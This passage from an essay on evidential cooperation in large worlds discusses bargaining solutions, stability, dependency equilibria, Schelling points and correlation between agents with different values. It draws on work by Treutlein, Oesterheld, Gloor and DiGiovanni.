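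The new baseline does make the two requirements compatible, because every core outcome gives each agent at least her new no-deal payoff. The agents still need a way to choose among core outcomes. They could choose the one with the largest product of gains, but in the weak-partner example that product is zero for every core outcome because player 3 never gains anything. Treutlein lists the choice of a stable solution as an open question.

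Treutlein also recommends looking at the ROSE value, a bargaining solution that a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed in 2022. It deals with some threats. If each player acquires a button that destroys another player's utility without lowering their own, the ROSE value stays the same, so nobody gains by building one.

Other threats still benefit the player who makes them, although less than under Nash's approach. If an action would earn one player $10 and cost another $100, the first can expect about $10 for not taking it. Some games also have more than one ROSE solution, so agents who cannot communicate have to choose among them. The ROSE value guarantees each player at least what they could secure alone, but Diffractor's list of requirements includes no such guarantee for groups, so it does not solve the problem of groups leaving the agreement.

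### Agents who contribute little

Another advantage of requiring stability, according to Treutlein, is that agents who contribute very little to a compromise cannot gain a lot from it. Oesterheld, by contrast, argues that we should help even agents who cannot help us.

His argument uses a "donation ladder", in which a long line of people who think alike each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person. None of them knows her position in line or can repay the person who helped her. But if one of them gives, the person before her has probably given too, so she can expect $5 instead of $2. Similarly, an agent who helps others who cannot help her has reason to expect help from agents she cannot help.

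Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate on the basis of correlation at all. Every cooperator can adopt that rule knowing that it will not exclude her. Rules that exclude more agents are risky, because if an agent looks for ways to exclude others to her own advantage, this is evidence that others are looking for ways to exclude her.

Oesterheld allows for differences in correlation. Suppose two agents can each keep a benefit or give the other a larger one, and each is 80 percent likely to do whatever the other does. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the benefit given is more than 1.67 times the benefit kept, since 1 / (0.8 − 0.2) is about 1.67. If the correlation were weaker, the ratio would have to be higher. He leaves open whether this would lead agents to cluster with those most like them.

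Under the heading "Inclusivity is not always better", CLR gives a different reason for limiting the compromise. Working out how to help three hundred value systems takes far more effort than helping three, and each additional one leaves less attention for the rest. Agents with limited time may therefore do best to concentrate on values they know well. This argument favors leaving out values that are hard to understand, regardless of how much their holders contribute. It doesn't apply to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who would include everyone.

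The dispute between Oesterheld and Treutlein depends largely on whether agents know their positions. If the people on the ladder know theirs, the first knows she has no predecessor, so she keeps her $2. The second can predict this and keeps hers, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Everyone keeping $2 is then the only outcome in the core. If the same people stood in a circle, each could know her position and still get $5, because everyone would have a predecessor and no group could do better by leaving. So an agreement can be stable without agents repaying one another directly, but they have a reason to drop anyone who they know contributes nothing to the others.

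The weak-partner example works like the ladder with known positions, because players 1 and 2 know they are not player 3. Suppose instead that each agent were equally likely to be in any of the three positions, and that their units of utility were comparable. Each would expect 4.78 from the Nash solution, which includes the weak partner, but only 4.33 if the two stronger players cooperated without the third, so all would agree in advance to include the weak partner. The two who turned out to be stronger would then have to keep to an agreement that gave them 4.33 each when they could get 5 by leaving.

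## Would correlated agents choose the same compromise?

Agents who cannot talk can still carry out a compromise if each has good reason to expect the others to carry out the same one. The standard tool for studying such expectations is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing her own action while the others' actions stay fixed. When utilities are additively separable, each agent in such an equilibrium pursues only her own values. But an agent in ECL does not treat the others' actions as fixed, because her own choice is evidence about them.

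Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is best for her, given what it indicates about the others. In the letter game, suppose the players believe that everyone will answer C, and that if any one of them answered D, the rest would too. A player then expects $38 from C and $5 from D, so the belief is a dependency equilibrium.

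### Consistent beliefs allow many compromises

Treutlein generalizes Spohn's folk theorem. If an outcome is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium, some dependency equilibrium leads to it.

Suppose the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own values, and take any outcome that is at least as good for everyone. Suppose also that each agent believes the others will do their part in bringing about that outcome if she does hers, and will pursue their own values if she does anything else. Doing her part then gives her that outcome, while doing anything else gives her at most what she would get with no deal. So doing her part is best, whichever such outcome we take.

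In the two-kinds example, agents could therefore consistently settle on any common weights that benefit both sides. They could also settle on a wasteful outcome such as (0.8, 0.3), or on no cooperation at all. Some dependency equilibria, including one that leads to the threat-based solution, leave someone worse off than no deal would. Treutlein accepts that the concept of dependency equilibrium does not narrow down what agents should expect of one another.

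### The case for the Nash solution as a Schelling point

If consistency does not single out a compromise, agents might still choose a Schelling point, an option that agents who cannot communicate each pick because it stands out. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be one.

Part of the case for the solution is that it follows from a few simple axioms, even with many agents. The economist Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that one can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with multilateral stability, which requires that if we fix some agents' payoffs and let the rest renegotiate what remains, they get the same payoffs as before. Treutlein finds this very appealing, and finds the axioms for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with more than two agents contrived by comparison.

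Models of actual negotiation also lead to the Nash solution. In the best-known model, two people take turns making offers, and negotiations may break down after any rejection. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. Nobody makes offers in ECL, so this result is relevant only if reasoning about distant agents resembles negotiating with them, which Treutlein hopes but does not show.

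Finally, Treutlein expects other civilizations to discover the Nash solution early, because maximizing the product of everyone's gains is a simple idea. On Google Scholar, searches for the Nash solution consistently found more than ten times as many papers as searches for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But this is evidence from only one civilization, and Treutlein concedes that the difference may partly reflect Nash's fame and the fact that his solution came first.

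Treutlein calls the argument informal. It assumes that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds them, similar agents will find the same ones. That is a judgment about psychology, not a result in game theory. Even if all the agents settled on the Nash solution, they would still have to agree on the no-deal outcome and on whom to count as a party. In a comment about bargaining between agents who can read each other's programs, DiGiovanni notes that games with unequal positions have several Schelling points that seem fair.

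So far we have taken an agent's beliefs about the others as given and then asked which action is best. Treutlein points out that these two steps are hard to separate, because the others are trying to predict her while she is trying to predict them. What she should expect of them may depend on how she has committed to respond to them. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, thought that writing on ECL had underemphasized this problem, and connected it with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. A reader commenting on the FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives the example of two people who are alike except that only one of them reasons about ECL. That reasoning may itself break the correlation between them.

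### What a mismatch costs

If the agents don't settle on the same compromise, how much they lose depends on what each can do for the others. The table shows our calculation of what happens in the two-kinds example when the two sides follow different rules.

| Majority's agents | Minority's agents | Majority gets | Minority gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue own values | Pursue own values | 0.75 | 0.25 |
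| Weight each agent equally | Weight each set of values equally | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Weight each set of values equally | Weight each agent equally | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Weight each set of values equally | Weight each set of values equally | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weight each agent equally | Pursue own values | 0.71 | 0.49 |

In the second row, each side uses the summing rule that favors it. Both still gain, and the result is 98 percent of the way to the frontier. If they used common weights that divided utility in the same proportion, they would get (0.91, 0.42). They lose even less if they disagree about how to apply the Nash solution. If the majority counts agents as parties and the minority counts sets of values, they get (0.91, 0.41), which is 99.9 percent of the way to the frontier.

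Little is lost because the frontier is curved. An agent who has been working only for her own values can give the other side 0.1 units by giving up just 0.005 of her own. Treutlein connects this with the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "marginal charity", that the helper gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of help. Even a compromise biased toward oneself therefore achieves much of the gain.

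Because all the agents also have the same options, a mixture of rules gives the average of what each rule would give if everyone followed it, weighted by how many agents follow each rule. So if each rule would benefit both sides when everyone follows it, any mixture benefits both sides too. Every rule we have compared in the two-kinds example meets this condition except giving each set of values equal weight. The majority loses in the last row because the minority doesn't cooperate at all, not because the two sides cooperate on different terms.

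Agents with different things to offer are less safe. In the cake game, suppose players 1 and 3 each follow the division they prefer. Player 1 follows Oesterheld's division and keeps her strawberry cake, while player 3 follows the other and sends player 2 half of hers. Player 2 gives away all three of her vanilla cakes under either division, so she ends up with only half a strawberry cake, which is worth 2 to her. She would have had 3 if she had kept her own cakes.

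With straight frontiers, agents can do badly even if they agree on both the weights and the outcome. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players chooses how much utility to produce for player 1 and for player 2. The two amounts must add up to 1, and one of them can be negative. Without a deal, the players get (0, 0), and the Nash solution is (1, 1). They can reach it if both choose (0.5, 0.5), or if one chooses (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if player 1 chooses (2, −1) and player 2 chooses (0.5, 0.5), they get (2.5, −0.5), which is worse for player 2 than no deal. The total is still 2, so the mismatch only shifts utility from player 2 to player 1.

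Treutlein doubts that this would matter much in practice, partly because (0.5, 0.5) stands out as the symmetrical choice. However, a nearly flat frontier causes a similar problem, because a slight difference in weights can then lead to very different actions. Agents who almost agree on the weights may still leave someone worse off.

### Using rough rules or a general commitment

Agents might not need exact weights. Oesterheld thinks rough heuristics are good enough in practice. In CLR's 2018 post on cooperation heuristics, Lukas Gloor offers a simple rule that agents should help other cooperators' values when they can do a lot for those values while giving up little, and avoid harming them for small gains. This rule doesn't require a formula for dividing the gains, but Gloor acknowledges that it is vague and captures far less than the full gains from trade.

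Gloor also considers whether agents in very different situations are still making the same decision. Some values are more common than others, some are easier to promote, and some are better known. Gloor answers that agents can share a general method for choosing heuristics even when it leads them to do different things. For example, four value systems might all support one project while another four support a second, and an agent with rare expertise might help a value system that few others can help.

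The method works only if agents apply it honestly. The post calls it "superrationalizing" when you think you are following one heuristic but are guided by another. It imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other cooperators share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities few share. Straightforwardists might decide it is enough to support whatever benefits many value systems. If they chose this rule because it suits them, they can't expect Complicatedists to choose it too. Complicatedists might instead devote themselves to protecting obscure value systems like their own.

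In the two-kinds example, this sort of bias does little harm because every agent can easily help both sides. Complicatedists are in a worse position. If only a few agents can help them, and those agents choose popular projects instead, Complicatedists may get nothing in return for their own help. According to the post, a value system could lose out even if everyone did only things that were good for the compromise overall.

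The FAQ illustrates the difficulty with an agent who can pay $1 to give us $10, while we can send that agent any amount we like. It is not obvious how much we should send to count as doing the same thing. The FAQ suggests a more abstract solution, which is to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone we cooperate with through ECL. It expresses optimism that this commitment is possible, that many agents would find it natural, and that agents face similar enough situations when they consider it. If so, it doesn't matter that their concrete options differ.

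A commenter on the FAQ doubts that people can make such a commitment, because intending to help others does not make one's future self do it. The future self will face a particular decision, which may be evidence only about what others do in similar situations, not about whether they made the original commitment. The proposal also leaves open which weights to use, since values can be combined in many ways. Agents could commit now and choose the weights later, but they would still have to choose compatible ones.

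The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that the differences in agents' options make ECL irrelevant, but disagrees with that conclusion. It reports Oesterheld's personal estimate, given in conversation, that acting on ECL is about as valuable as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 the resources of agents who share his values and face similar decisions.

### Whether agents with different values correlate

This all assumes that one agent's cooperation is evidence that agents with other values will cooperate. If it isn't, there is nobody to compromise with and the choice of weights doesn't matter. DiGiovanni, who works at CLR, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He argues that ECL may therefore not guide action for humans and early AIs, and probably doesn't for advanced superintelligences either.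 He has since written that the argument "basically holds up", though he doesn't consider the subject especially important.

In an earlier comment, DiGiovanni makes a stronger claim about functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though she were deciding for everyone who uses the same decision procedure. Drawing on an argument by Sylvester Kollin, he notes that real agents can only approximate the ideal version of this theory, and that two agents are very unlikely to use exactly the same approximations unless they are exact copies. Exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade. But evidential decision theory requires only that one agent's choice be some evidence about another's, so this argument does not rule out weaker correlations.

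The two-kinds example shows how strong those correlations need to be. Suppose an agent is considering the population-weighted Nash compromise, (0.92, 0.39). Adopting it makes others who share her values more likely to adopt it, which is worse for her, and makes the other side more likely to adopt it, which is better for her. By our calculation, a majority agent expects to gain only if the second increase in probability is at least about 25 percent as large as the first. For a minority agent, the threshold is about 53 percent. If correlations across values are weaker than that, this compromise fails even if everyone agrees on the weights.

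A more modest compromise could still work, because agents give up so little with their first concessions. Treutlein models two equally common kinds of agents with equal resources. As agents become less confident that others belong to the other kind, the gains from trade shrink. If returns to resources follow a square root, halving this confidence cuts the gains to roughly a quarter, because agents both give less help and expect to receive less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly. Treutlein thinks doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate can be modeled the same way. If so, weak correlation across values makes ECL less valuable, but agents still have reason to pursue it unless the correlation disappears or the remaining gains are too small.

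Correlation may also run in only one direction. Suppose agent A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, but not the other way around. The FAQ argues that A should help C, the agent whose choice is evidence about hers. She can then expect B to follow the same rule and help her. If A helped B instead, she could expect B to help C, and she would gain nothing. The FAQ says that Lukas Finnveden, whose *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists possible practical consequences of ECL, has made a related argument. The direction of correlation therefore affects whose values belong in the compromise, before anyone assigns weights to them.

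Finding out what those values are may be even harder. The FAQ expresses the hope that even a narrow group of correlated agents would have values roughly typical of a much larger group. But the shared genes and experiences that make two agents reason alike can also shape their values, so the agents who correlate with us may not be typical. Someone who accepted ECL in principle might then know too little about the others' values to act differently. This uncertainty doesn't rule out actions that benefit many different values, but it makes large sacrifices for any one of them harder to justify.

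Experience might not settle how strongly agents correlate. Suppose one agent considers making a cooperative commitment but decides against it because she predicts that another agent would respond badly. The other agent would have reciprocated. Because she never made the commitment, she gets no evidence that her prediction was wrong. Two agents could therefore have accurate beliefs about everything they can check and still disagree about what their choices reveal about each other.
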